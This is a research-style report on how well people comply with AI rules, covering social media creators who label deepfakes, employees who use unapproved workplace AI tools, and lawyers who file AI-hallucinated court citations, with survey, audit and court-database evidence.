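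The figures for individual accounts help explain why labels were missing. Only 38 accounts (10%) disclosed AI every time, and 112 (about 30%) never did. The other 229 disclosed it on some posts but not others. People who sometimes use a label must know it exists, so ignorance of the feature can't explain most of their omissions. A few of the unlabeled posts may have been cartoons that didn't need a label. Forgetfulness and haste probably account for many of the rest, given that one account posted 70 times in one day.

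Deliberate concealment seems to have been less common. When creators disclosed AI in the description, 85% put the disclosure near the beginning, where viewers could see it. But some creators removed their AI hashtags for a day and then restored them, perhaps because they thought the hashtags reduced their views.

These accounts are an extreme group. They exist to attract views, and AI Forensics found them through a TikTok feed it had steered towards AI content. Someone who posts one AI picture a year might be more careful about labelling it, or might never have heard of the rule.

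### Deepfakes in the summer of 2026

Rijsbosch and colleagues carried out a larger audit a year later. At the end of August 2026, they collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube using 20 search terms. Fifteen were about risky subjects, such as "war", "flood" and "trump", and five were about AI itself, such as "madewithai".

Three of the researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts for *deepfakes*, meaning realistic generated or manipulated content that a viewer could take for real. Among the 400 posts from the risk-related searches, they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had an official AI label from either the creator or the platform. Labels were generally more common among posts from the AI-related searches, which makes sense because a creator who writes "madewithai" under a video is already disclosing the use of AI.

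With only 43 deepfakes, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 20% to 47%. The figures for single platforms are even less certain, and search results for alarming subjects don't represent everything people post. But the unlabelled posts reached sizeable audiences. The deepfakes with visible view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

It is also hard to tell which posts are AI-made. The researchers checked each other's work and looked up some posts elsewhere online, but still classed 14 posts as "unclear". Five posts that they had classed as unclear or as showing no sign of manipulation turned out to carry an AI label. If experienced people miss fakes after studying them at length, the sample probably contained others that nobody found. The true labelling rate could therefore be lower or higher than 33%, depending on how many of the missed fakes carried labels.

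In the full collection, creators had added 42% of the AI labels on Instagram and 37% of those on TikTok. The other two platforms don't show who added a label. A year earlier, creators had added nearly all the labels that AI Forensics found on TikTok. The samples differ, but the change is large enough to suggest that TikTok had begun to do much more of the labeling. The change doesn't show that creators had become less honest, because their share of the labels falls whenever the platform adds more.

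### Tests of the platforms' own labels

An audit of other people's posts can't show how well automatic labelling works, because those posts may never have contained a signal for the platform to detect. Researchers can test it more directly by uploading AI content themselves and checking whether a label appears.

In the autumn of 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the largest share, 55%. TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with theirs.

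Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a smaller test in September, uploading 17 files from ten AI tools and checking them after 24 hours.

| Platform | Labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
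| YouTube | About half | 63% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

Across the four platforms in the September test, 36 of 59 uploads (61%) received a label. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% between the two tests is encouraging, but the size of the improvement is unclear because the tests used different files from different tools, and the second included only 17 uploads to Instagram.

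Fifteen of the 17 files in the September test contained a signal that the researchers could read with free tools, so missing information does not explain most of the missed labels. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, attributes some of the earlier failures to differences in what each platform could detect. In March, Instagram seemed to look for IPTC's own metadata tag but not for C2PA's record, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest looked for both but could read only the version of the C2PA record that OpenAI used, not Google's. An image could therefore carry a valid signal and still get no label because the platform did not look for that signal or could not read it.

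These tests were also easy, since the researchers left the signals in place. Someone who wants to pass off a fake as real can take a screenshot or use a tool that adds no signal. Automatic labelling from embedded signals still depends on users not interfering with the file, so it is likely to fail most often with the people who most want to deceive.

The platforms also remove signals. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the original metadata was gone, although SynthID and OpenAI's signal generally survived. Of the four platforms, only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded file. A person who saves a labelled video and posts it elsewhere can unintentionally lose the evidence that it was AI-generated.

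In June 2025, AI Forensics found a case in which a creator's AI disclosure was lost when someone else reposted the content. A YouTube channel that specialises in AI-made explosions had posted a clip of what looked like a nuclear blast and disclosed that it was AI-made. Someone then reposted the clip on TikTok as real footage from Iran, without a label, so the creator's compliance didn't help the people who saw the copy.

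Software that examines the picture could catch AI-generated files with no embedded signal. YouTube introduced such a system in May 2026, and the share of videos with AI labels rose sharply among those uploaded from July onwards, possibly as a result. The software can be wrong, and a false label could hurt an honest creator, so YouTube lets creators remove labels based only on this system. This is fair to people whose real footage looks artificial, but it means that labeling a fake with no embedded signal still depends on the creator's honesty.

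### Whether a label costs views

Creators have a reason to leave the label off if they expect viewers to hold it against them. LeeYouk interviewed two creators. One made finance posts for an Instagram magazine and used AI to extend pictures to fit the layout. This creator had not disclosed the edits, partly because they seemed too minor and partly for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. The other recalled a backlash against an artist who had used AI only to adjust the colours of an animation.

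Two interviews can't show how common this worry is, but they may help explain why creators in the June 2025 audit were much less likely to disclose AI in mixed videos than in fully synthetic ones. Creators who only correct colours have little to gain from a label that reads the same on an invented war scene.

It is less clear whether the fear is justified. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 which report that engagement can fall when a post has an AI label. LeeYouk cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, even when disclosure was compulsory. By contrast, Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 that found little or no effect on engagement. Neither of AI Forensics' audits found a link between labels and a video's reach or engagement on TikTok.

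The studies measured different things. In one of the two studies in Tubefilter's article, people reported how likely they were to engage with a post, which may not match what they do while scrolling. AI Forensics observed real behaviour, but it compared posts that creators had chosen to label with posts they had chosen not to label. If creators tend to label videos that are obviously artificial, viewers learn nothing new from the label, and this comparison would find no penalty even if one exists for convincing fakes. The penalty is probably very small for a dancing cartoon cat and much larger for a fake news report. If so, creators have the strongest incentive to leave out the label where viewers most need it.

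Creators also act on how they believe labels affect view counts, regardless of what the studies find, and they risked little by leaving the label off. Meta's rules in 2025 said that users "may" face penalties for failing to label, and AI Forensics concluded that TikTok did nothing to enforce consistent labelling. Because hardly anyone is penalised, even a small expected loss of views can be reason enough not to label a post.

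When only some creators comply, labels can mislead people. In an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, which LeeYouk describes, labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images. But they also made people more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, and more sceptical of true claims with labelled images. People seemed to take a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the lack of one as a sign that it was true. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite similar findings for misleading AI content without a label. When two-thirds of deepfakes have no label, as in their sample, the labels on the others may make the unlabelled ones more convincing.

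TikTok has responded in part by teaching its users to recognise AI-generated content. Tubefilter doubts that this will achieve much while the app makes it easy and profitable to post AI videos. Like labelling, this approach also depends on users, because viewers must recognise content that three experts with plenty of time could not always identify.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, divides the duty to label AI content between the makers of AI tools and the people who use them. Providers of generative tools must mark the output in a form that software can read. *Deployers*, the people or organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, must tell viewers when something they publish is a deepfake. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, the fine for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide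 turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act defines deepfakes broadly, as AI-made or manipulated images, audio and video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the Commission's guidance, the thing depicted need not be real if it could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person may qualify. Lighter rules apply to obviously artistic or satirical works.

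The disclosure duty does not cover people who use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity", and the Commission has changed its interpretation of that phrase. Under the draft guidelines that the European Commission (2026) published in May, a person who made a deepfake of the local mayor to criticise a policy and shared it on social media would have had to label it, because a public post that might affect political debate was not purely personal. The final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (European Commission, 2026) list deepfakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity as exempt. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could still read the Act more strictly.

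One argument for the exemption is that millions of people share AI pictures for fun, and no regulator could investigate them all or would want to fine a teenager for a harmless fake photo. But the exemption depends on who made the post, not on how many people see it or how badly it misleads them, and a private person's fake of a politician can reach as many viewers as a company's.

Someone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as a professional, so an influencer with steady advertising income has to disclose deepfakes. Other cases are harder to judge. Of the 354 bulk-posting accounts that AI Forensics followed, 129 had enough followers to join TikTok's main payment programme, but only 13% of the accounts' videos met its conditions for payment. Some sold products or looked for sponsors instead. A regulator who found an unlabelled deepfake on such an account might have to learn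 who ran the account and what it earned before knowing whether the duty to disclose applied.

Platforms that only host other people's posts are not deployers either. The European Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but the AI Act doesn't require them to. The Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way very large platforms can reduce risk, but doesn't require it. It does require platforms to enforce their own terms, including any labelling rule they set. Gao and colleagues describe China as the only country with a nationwide rule requiring labels on every kind of AI-generated content in public online spaces.

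It is too early to say whether Article 50 has changed anything. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected their posts less than a month after it took effect. Generative tools also had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty, according to Akin Gump's *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act* (2026), although Rijsbosch and colleagues say this extension applied only to tools already on the market.

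Whether a private individual must label an AI-generated video depends on the platform. Someone who posts a realistic AI video of the mayor on Instagram without a label breaks Instagram's rules but not, on the Commission's reading, the AI Act. On X, neither the platform's rules nor the Act, on the same reading, requires that person to label the video, though X may still remove it if it falls into a banned category. The company whose tool made the video must mark the file even when the customer is exempt. Viewers on X will learn that the video is fake if the mark is still in the file when it reaches X and X reads it.

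## Employers' rules on unapproved AI tools

Employers have authority over their staff, so a rule should be more likely to work in an office than on a social network. Many employers have rules to limit *unapproved AI use*, meaning employees' use of AI tools that their employer has not allowed. This is often called "shadow AI", after "shadow IT", an older term for software that staff adopt without telling the IT department.

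### What the rules ask for

A typical rule requires staff to use only approved tools and to keep confidential information out of AI systems. One public body listed in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, for example, lets employees use Microsoft's Copilot, but they may not enter confidential or personal data and must check that the output is accurate. The questionnaire in *Chat First, Worry Later* (2026), a study of people who use ChatGPT at work, lists other conditions employers can set, such as compulsory training before access and limits on sharing the output outside the company. Some employers also want staff to disclose when they have used AI.

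The main danger is that employers lose control of their information. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in September 2026 that a consumer AI service may store what employees enter or use it to improve the service, according to ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*. AI agents add another risk, because an attacker who takes over an agent gains whatever access the employee gave it.

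Samsung, the best-known early case, banned generative AI tools for its staff in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). More recently, the Dutch city of Eindhoven checked what its employees had uploaded to public AI sites in the 30 days ending on 23 October 2025. It found files containing personal data, including CVs and records from youth social services, according to the marketing writer Lintermans. *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) attributes the leak to ignorance and convenience rather than malice.

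These cases don't show how often an upload leads to damage, since a pasted contract may sit unread on a server for years. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 IBM study in which one organisation in five had a breach because of unapproved AI. Breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of unapproved use. But careless organisations may have both more unapproved AI and more expensive breaches, so the AI may not be the cause of the extra cost.

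### What employees admit in surveys

The largest survey is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), in which Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues questioned more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries. Among employees who used AI at work, 44% said they had used it in ways that violated their employer's policies or guidelines, including the 13% who had done so only "rarely". About 48% had uploaded company information to a public AI tool, and 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether it was allowed. KPMG sells advice on AI, but the university team led the design, data collection and analysis, according to the study's Australian summary.

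A higher figure, 71%, received wide attention when the NCSC cited it on 7 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks* traces it to Microsoft. The polling company Censuswide had surveyed 2,003 British employees for Microsoft 11 months earlier, in October 2025. Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 71% had used "unapproved consumer AI tools" at work at some point. Microsoft sells enterprise-grade AI, and the same announcement quotes the head of Microsoft UK saying that "only enterprise-grade AI" has both the features employees want and the security their employers need.

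Wakefield Research conducted the third survey in April 2026 for PagerDuty, which makes software for handling IT failures. It questioned 1,250 office workers in Australia, Japan, Britain and the United States, all of whom worked outside IT at companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. PagerDuty's *66% of Office Professionals Have Used AI Tools or Services at Work* (2026) reports that 66% had used AI tools at work even though they believed company policy did not allow it. The figure was 63% in Britain, according to PagerDuty's British report, and 70% in Australia, according to *Australian office staff flout AI rules, study finds* (Mitchell, 2026).

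Other surveys give quite different numbers. In *Shadow AI in government*, Butler (2026) reports that 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not approved.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | British employees | Ever used an unapproved consumer AI tool | 71% |
| PagerDuty | Office workers at large companies who had used AI for work | Ever used a tool they believed was forbidden | 66% |
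| Gillespie and colleagues | Employees in 47 countries who used AI at work | Ever used AI against policies or guidelines | 44% |
| Butler | Government professionals | Use an unsanctioned AI tool | 27% |

### Why the survey figures differ

One reason is that an unapproved tool isn't necessarily a forbidden one. In Microsoft's survey, 28% of employees gave the lack of a company-approved tool as a reason for using unapproved ones. If their employer also had no rule about AI, they hadn't broken any rule by doing so.

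The figures also depend on the time period they cover. Somebody who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 will always count towards an "ever used" figure. Hale (2026), in *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever*, puts monthly use at half of workers, which is a measure of regular use rather than a single lapse.

Headlines also tend to omit the group that a percentage refers to. PagerDuty's headline gives a figure of 66% for "office professionals", but the figure covers only those who had used AI for work. If, for example, 80% of the sample had used AI for work, the share of all office professionals would be 53%. Academic papers can make the same mistake. *Detecting Shadow AI* quotes a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 75% of knowledge workers used generative AI and 78% of those users brought their own tools, which comes to just under 60% of all workers surveyed. *If You're Very Clever,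 No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) reports the same result as about 78% of all 31,000 people surveyed.

The samples are another weakness. PagerDuty's pollster invited people by email to an online survey, and those who accept may be unusually interested in AI or may click through the questions quickly. Of the respondents who had used forbidden tools, 48% said they had faced formal consequences such as a warning or disciplinary action. This is hard to believe, because it would mean large companies had formally punished nearly a third of their AI-using office staff over AI (48% of 66%).

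Some polls survey the wrong people. Teramind, which sells employee-monitoring software, surveyed 300 security leaders, according to Human Resources Director's *Shadow AI governance gap is widest among senior leaders, report finds* (2026). Yet its findings include the claim that 48% of employees would keep using AI if their employer banned it, which security leaders can only guess.

### What network and browser logs show

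Logs record what people do on company systems, so they don't depend on people remembering or admitting what they did. The companies that publish log data also sell security products, but their measurements are still more informative than a poll.

Netskope, a cloud security company, analysed anonymised records from millions of users, covering October 2024 to October 2025. The share of AI users who used personal AI apps at work fell from 78% to 47% in that time, while the share with accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%, with some people using both.

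The share of AI users on personal apps fell sharply, but the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled over the same period. An organisation that began with 100 AI users, 78 of them on personal apps, would have ended with 300 users, 141 of them on personal apps. As with the pinned message in r/science, the rate improved but more people did the unwanted thing, here about 80% more. This calculation combines averages from many organisations, and using a personal account isn't a breach if the employer permits it.

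Netskope also counts the times its software detects sensitive data going to an AI app against company policy. The average organisation had 223 such incidents a month, caused by 3% of its AI users. The most common material was source code, as in Samsung's case. Incidents doubled in a year while prompts grew sixfold, so detected incidents per prompt fell by about two-thirds. But half of the organisations had no enforceable data policy for AI apps, and Netskope believes many uploads there went undetected.

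The security company LayerX collects similar data from employees' browsers. Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* (2026) uses this data and reports that 47% of workplace AI conversations took place through personal accounts. Of the conversations under a company email address, 14% used a personal subscription instead of the employer's licence. More than half of all conversations therefore fell outside company licences.

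The same records give reason to doubt the highest survey figures. Only 18% of employees in LayerX's data used any AI tool in a given week. In Microsoft's survey, 51% said they used unapproved tools every week, although it is unclear whether this means 51% of all employees or of the 71%. Even the second reading gives 36%, twice LayerX's figure for all AI tools.

The two groups worked for different employers, and browser records miss anything an employee does on a phone. Half of PagerDuty's respondents said they had used a personal device to complete work with AI. The true share of employees who regularly use unapproved tools is probably between the figures from the logs and the surveys, and it is likely to vary widely between workplaces.

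Headlines can also misrepresent log data. Underhill (2025), in *77% of Employees Share Company Secrets on ChatGPT, Report Warns*, describes an earlier LayerX report. In the article itself, 77% is ChatGPT's share of online access to language models, and about 18% of employees paste data into AI tools, not all of it secret.

### Why employees use unapproved tools

Many employees don't know the rule. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026) asked 65 people in one software organisation about its AI policy. Forty-one were unaware of any policy, 18 knew of one but were unclear about the details, and six said they knew it and followed it. The study did not establish whether a policy existed, so there may have been none to know about. Other employees may believe they are complying when they aren't. An employee who logs in to ChatGPT with her work email could easily assume her employer's contract covers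 her.

Sometimes an employer has no approved tool, or the approved one is worse than what people have at home. In Microsoft's survey, 41% of employees said they used consumer tools because they were used to them in their personal life. In PagerDuty's, 44% had used AI to get around the limitations of company-approved tools. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* reports that the NCSC also blames unclear or overly strict policies and approved tools that don't meet employees' needs.

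Obeying a ban on AI tools is unusually hard for some employees. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals, for whom AI can replace slow screen-reader work. Some whose companies had banned AI admitted using it secretly, and described having to choose between obeying the ban and keeping up with their work.

Employees also benefit immediately from using an unapproved tool, while the harm is uncertain and usually falls on someone else. A worker who pastes a spreadsheet into a chatbot saves an hour today. If the data leaks next year, the victims may be customers, and perhaps nobody will connect the leak to that worker.

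Managers don't always set a better example. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of respondents thought that leaders had different AI rules from everyone else or that the company applied the rules differently to them. Most of the senior leaders agreed. One interviewed software professional who sometimes managed others had "turned a blind eye" to AI use when it seemed to improve the work. Expertise doesn't guarantee compliance either. According to Akamai, news outlets reported in early 2026 that an official had put internal documents from America's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency into a public AI tool.

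### Earlier research on security rules

Long before ChatGPT, researchers studied why employees break computer security rules, and several of their explanations apply to AI. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) argues that employees will tolerate only so much inconvenience for the sake of security. Once a company's demands exceed that limit, people begin to skip them. A ban on an AI tool that saves an hour a day uses up a lot of that tolerance.

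Vance, Siponen and Pahnila found in *Motivating IS Security Compliance* (2012) that employees' existing habits also affected whether they intended to follow security rules. PagerDuty's results suggest that AI habits often form outside work, since 89% of those who used AI for work had started using a tool at work after trying it in their personal life.

The evidence for punishment is weaker. In *Neutralization* (2010), Siponen and Vance found that the excuses people make to themselves, such as that nobody will get hurt, predicted their intention to break a rule better than the threat of sanctions did. In *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2019), Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot combined results from 95 papers and found that employees' attitudes and moral beliefs were more closely related to compliance than punishment was. Much of this research measured people's stated intentions, which may differ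 from what they do when a deadline is near. Employers also can't punish violations they don't detect, which can include uploads from private phones.

### Bans, training, blocking and approved tools

Gillespie and colleagues suggest that bans may be ineffective. Among AI users whose employer had banned generative AI, 67% reported behaviour such as uploading company information to public tools, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Employers with the most sensitive data may be the most likely to impose a ban, which could explain part of the difference.

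A larger problem is that the comparison covers only people who use AI. The figures leave out anyone who obeys a ban by not using AI, so the people counted under a ban are mostly those willing to break it. Suppose 30 of 100 employees still use AI under a ban, and 67% of them, or 20 people, upload company data. At a company without a policy, where 80 of 100 employees use AI and 33% of them upload company data, that would be 26 people. The ban would have reduced the number of people uploading data even though the percentage among AI users was twice as high.

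Some evidence suggests that restrictions stop some employees from using AI. About 27% of employees in the study never used AI at work, and 14% of those, or roughly 4% of all employees, said one reason was that their employer had not approved or allowed it. By comparison, only 6% reported an outright ban, but the two groups may not overlap much, because an employer can forbid particular tools without banning AI.

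Blocking AI websites on the company network doesn't depend on employees choosing to comply, so it works much like a provider-side measure. Eindhoven blocked them after its leak and allowed only Copilot within its own secured systems. Netskope calls blocking "very effective" because the number of AI apps it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number used by the average organisation rose only from six to eight, but its customers' staff may not have used most of the new apps even without a block. A network block also doesn't cover employees' own phones. The NCSC considers it impossible to block every AI tool and advises organisations to reduce unapproved use rather than expect to eliminate it.

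Training should help employees who don't know the rule, and participants in *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* asked for more of it. They also asked for tools suitable for sensitive information, which training can't provide. None of the surveys measured whether training reduced breaches.

A good approved tool removes much of the reason to break the rule, because employees can comply without giving up the benefits of AI. Some hospitals provide one. The medical centre in *Evaluating a large language model's ability to answer clinicians' requests* restricts the entry of proprietary data into public tools but gives staff an internal chatbot that runs GPT-4 behind its own firewall. In November 2023, a children's hospital launched a similar system that can handle patients' health information. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, a study of that system, notes that data on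 how hospital employees use such tools are sparse.

Netskope's figures are the closest available to a before-and-after comparison. As managed accounts spread, the share of AI users who relied only on personal apps fell from 74% to 38%. This is consistent with people switching when they get an approved tool, but employers were also writing policies and blocking apps that year, and Netskope had no comparison group. The share using both kinds of account rose from 4% to 9%, which Netskope takes as a sign that the approved tools still lacked convenience or features that people wanted.

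There is little good evidence on which response works best. An employer could produce some by giving an approved tool to randomly chosen departments first and comparing their network logs with those of the departments still waiting. It would need to count both the users of unapproved tools and their uploads of sensitive data, and to survey employees anonymously about using these tools on personal phones.

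An approved tool protects confidential data only if its contract and settings protect that data, and its answers can still be wrong. In Gillespie and colleagues' study, 66% of employees who used AI had relied on its output without evaluating it. In a profession such as law, doing so can lead to penalties.

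## Lawyers' duty to check AI-written filings

Lawyers should be more likely to follow rules on AI use than almost any other group of users. They train for years, hold a licence they can lose, and sign what they file in court. They had to check their sources long before chatbots existed, and looking up whether a case is real usually takes a minute or two. Judges also punish offenders publicly and by name. If lawyers break a clear rule under these conditions, there is little reason to expect the general public to do better.

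### The duty and the warnings

Lawyers cite earlier court decisions to support their arguments, but generative AI sometimes invents these decisions or misstates what they held, an error known as *hallucination*. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure makes a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court responsible for it, whatever tool produced the draft. The American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to AI in its Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, points out that the opinion sets no fixed standard for checking, because the amount required depends on the tool and the task.

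Courts disagree about whether AI needs its own rule. According to Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring anyone filing a document to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked any AI-generated text. The court dropped the proposal after many of the 13 public comments called it unnecessary. Florida's Supreme Court decided the other way in May 2026 and now requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). This is a self-declaration, so a lawyer who hasn't checked can still sign it.

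AI tools carry warnings too, such as the small print under a chatbot's text box, but some advertising has undercut them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, tracked what legal technology companies claimed about hallucinations in their products. Most overclaimed and eventually backtracked, at least implicitly, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026). UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which specialist legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they retrieve real documents before answering. A lawyer who had paid for one of these tools could easily have thought that the warnings applied only to general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

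### Mata v. Avianca

The first well-known case was an injury claim against the airline Avianca. The claimant's lawyers in New York had a research subscription with limited access to federal cases, so they used ChatGPT. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When Avianca's lawyers and the judge questioned these decisions, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

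On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in total. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to the summary in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, he was punishing more than the original failure to check, because he found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith by continuing to defend the fake opinions.

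The case received worldwide publicity, and the programmer Simon Willison predicted at the time that it would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. In May 2025, Willison (2025) called this prediction naive. Charlotin's new database already listed 116 cases, 20 of them from that month.

### What the database counts

Charlotin began the database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem in court, as Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. It lists decisions from courts and tribunals around the world that found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone doesn't qualify a case for inclusion, but Charlotin includes some decisions in which the court never confirmed the use of AI. Some judges gave only a warning rather than a penalty.

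The total reached 712 decisions by late December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It was 2,184 on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States, and 2,334 by 23 November. The US share is partly explained by American court records being easier to search than most.

These totals include many people who are not lawyers. When Vaquill downloaded the data in October, 885 of the 1,492 American entries concerned people representing themselves and 587 involved a lawyer. The rest were mostly experts, judges and prosecutors. People representing themselves have no legal training, often can't afford the commercial databases, and may not know that a chatbot can invent a case. The 587 entries involving lawyers are therefore the relevant ones for judging whether trained people follow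 a clear rule.

Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted the American entries by year on 27 July 2026. The lawyer figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Vaquill's later count.

| Year | All US cases | Lawyers | People representing themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 | – |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 | – |
| 2025 | 524 | 208 | 308 |
| 2026, to 27 July | 668 | 256 | 405 |

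By 12 October, the number of lawyers' cases for 2026 had risen to 361.

### The missing denominator

These figures look like a collapse in professional standards, but they don't give a compliance rate. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI, or how many of those they checked. The number of reported cases depends on four things:

**Reported cases = AI-assisted filings × share filed unchecked × share of those with a fake × share of fakes that courts report**

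Reported cases can therefore rise while lawyers become more careful. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Filed unchecked | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Unchecked filings with a fake | 25% | 10% | 2% |
| Fakes that courts report | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| **Reported cases** | **50** | **300** | **180** |

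Between the first and second years, the share of careless filings halves and the AI makes fewer mistakes. Reported cases still rise sixfold, because lawyers use AI more and courts catch more fakes. In the third year, reported cases fall because the AI has improved, even though lawyers become less careful. A lawyer who files a chatbot's draft unread has broken the rule even if every citation is real, but the database never records that breach.

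AI use in the courts has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports on a Stanford study that found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. That finding helps estimate how many filings involve AI, but it doesn't show how many of them anyone checked. Detection has probably also improved, since opposing lawyers now have good reason to look up every case.

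Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that nearly 147,000 references from 2025 were hallucinated. Even spread over all 111 million, that would be about one in 755, and the rate for 2025 alone must be higher because the audit also covered other years. A similar audit would measure hallucinated citations in court filings more fully, but it would have to sample filings at random, including those that nobody had challenged.

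### The fall in 2026

The Fifth Circuit wrote in February 2026 that the problem "shows no sign of abating". Charlotin's quarterly count has since fallen, from 462 decisions in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by 23 November. According to Robert, Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools.

Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November but listed 117 decisions for the fourth quarter to date, so at least 33 of the additions were decisions from before that quarter. The errors may also have become harder to spot. Elrod notes that they are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to a real case, which a search for the case's name won't reveal.

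Earlier evidence on the models was mixed. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of fake citations fell from around 25% in early versions to 1.23% in the best version from 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Charlotin could still be right about 2026, since today's models are newer than any in the test. If he is, improvements by AI providers reduced fake citations after three years of publicity had failed to do so.

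The database does support the narrower conclusion that publicity and penalties have not ended the practice. American courts dealt with at least 361 cases involving lawyers in roughly the first nine months of 2026, more than in the previous three years combined. That is roughly one case for every 3,600 of the country's about 1.3 million lawyers, although many of them never file anything in court. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered".

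Even a small number of unchecked filings can include serious cases. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* describes a filing for which ChatGPT invented police testimony.

### Which lawyers, and what they told judges

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examines 114 American cases, decided up to October 2025, in which lawyers submitted such filings. The cases involved 129 firms or government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The claimant's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defence in 31%. Court records named the AI tool in only 34 cases, about half of which involved ChatGPT.

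Here too, there is no count of AI-assisted filings by firm size, and small firms might file most of them. But Pfefferkorn's explanation is plausible. Lawyers in small practices have heavy caseloads and little support, so they benefit most from a tool that saves time and have the fewest colleagues to catch its mistakes. In April 2026 a large firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, which advises OpenAI, also filed a brief with more than 40 false citations, according to freeCodeCamp.

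Liu and colleagues note that some lawyers told judges they had no time to check their AI-written filings. In many of Pfefferkorn's cases, the lawyer had not understood that AI tools could be wrong. Langham lists lawyers' apologies, denials, and attempts to blame subordinates or the tool. One Colorado lawyer falsely blamed an intern. The lawyer in *Fletcher*, whose brief contained 16 fabricated quotations, first said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". She did not admit using AI until the court asked her directly.

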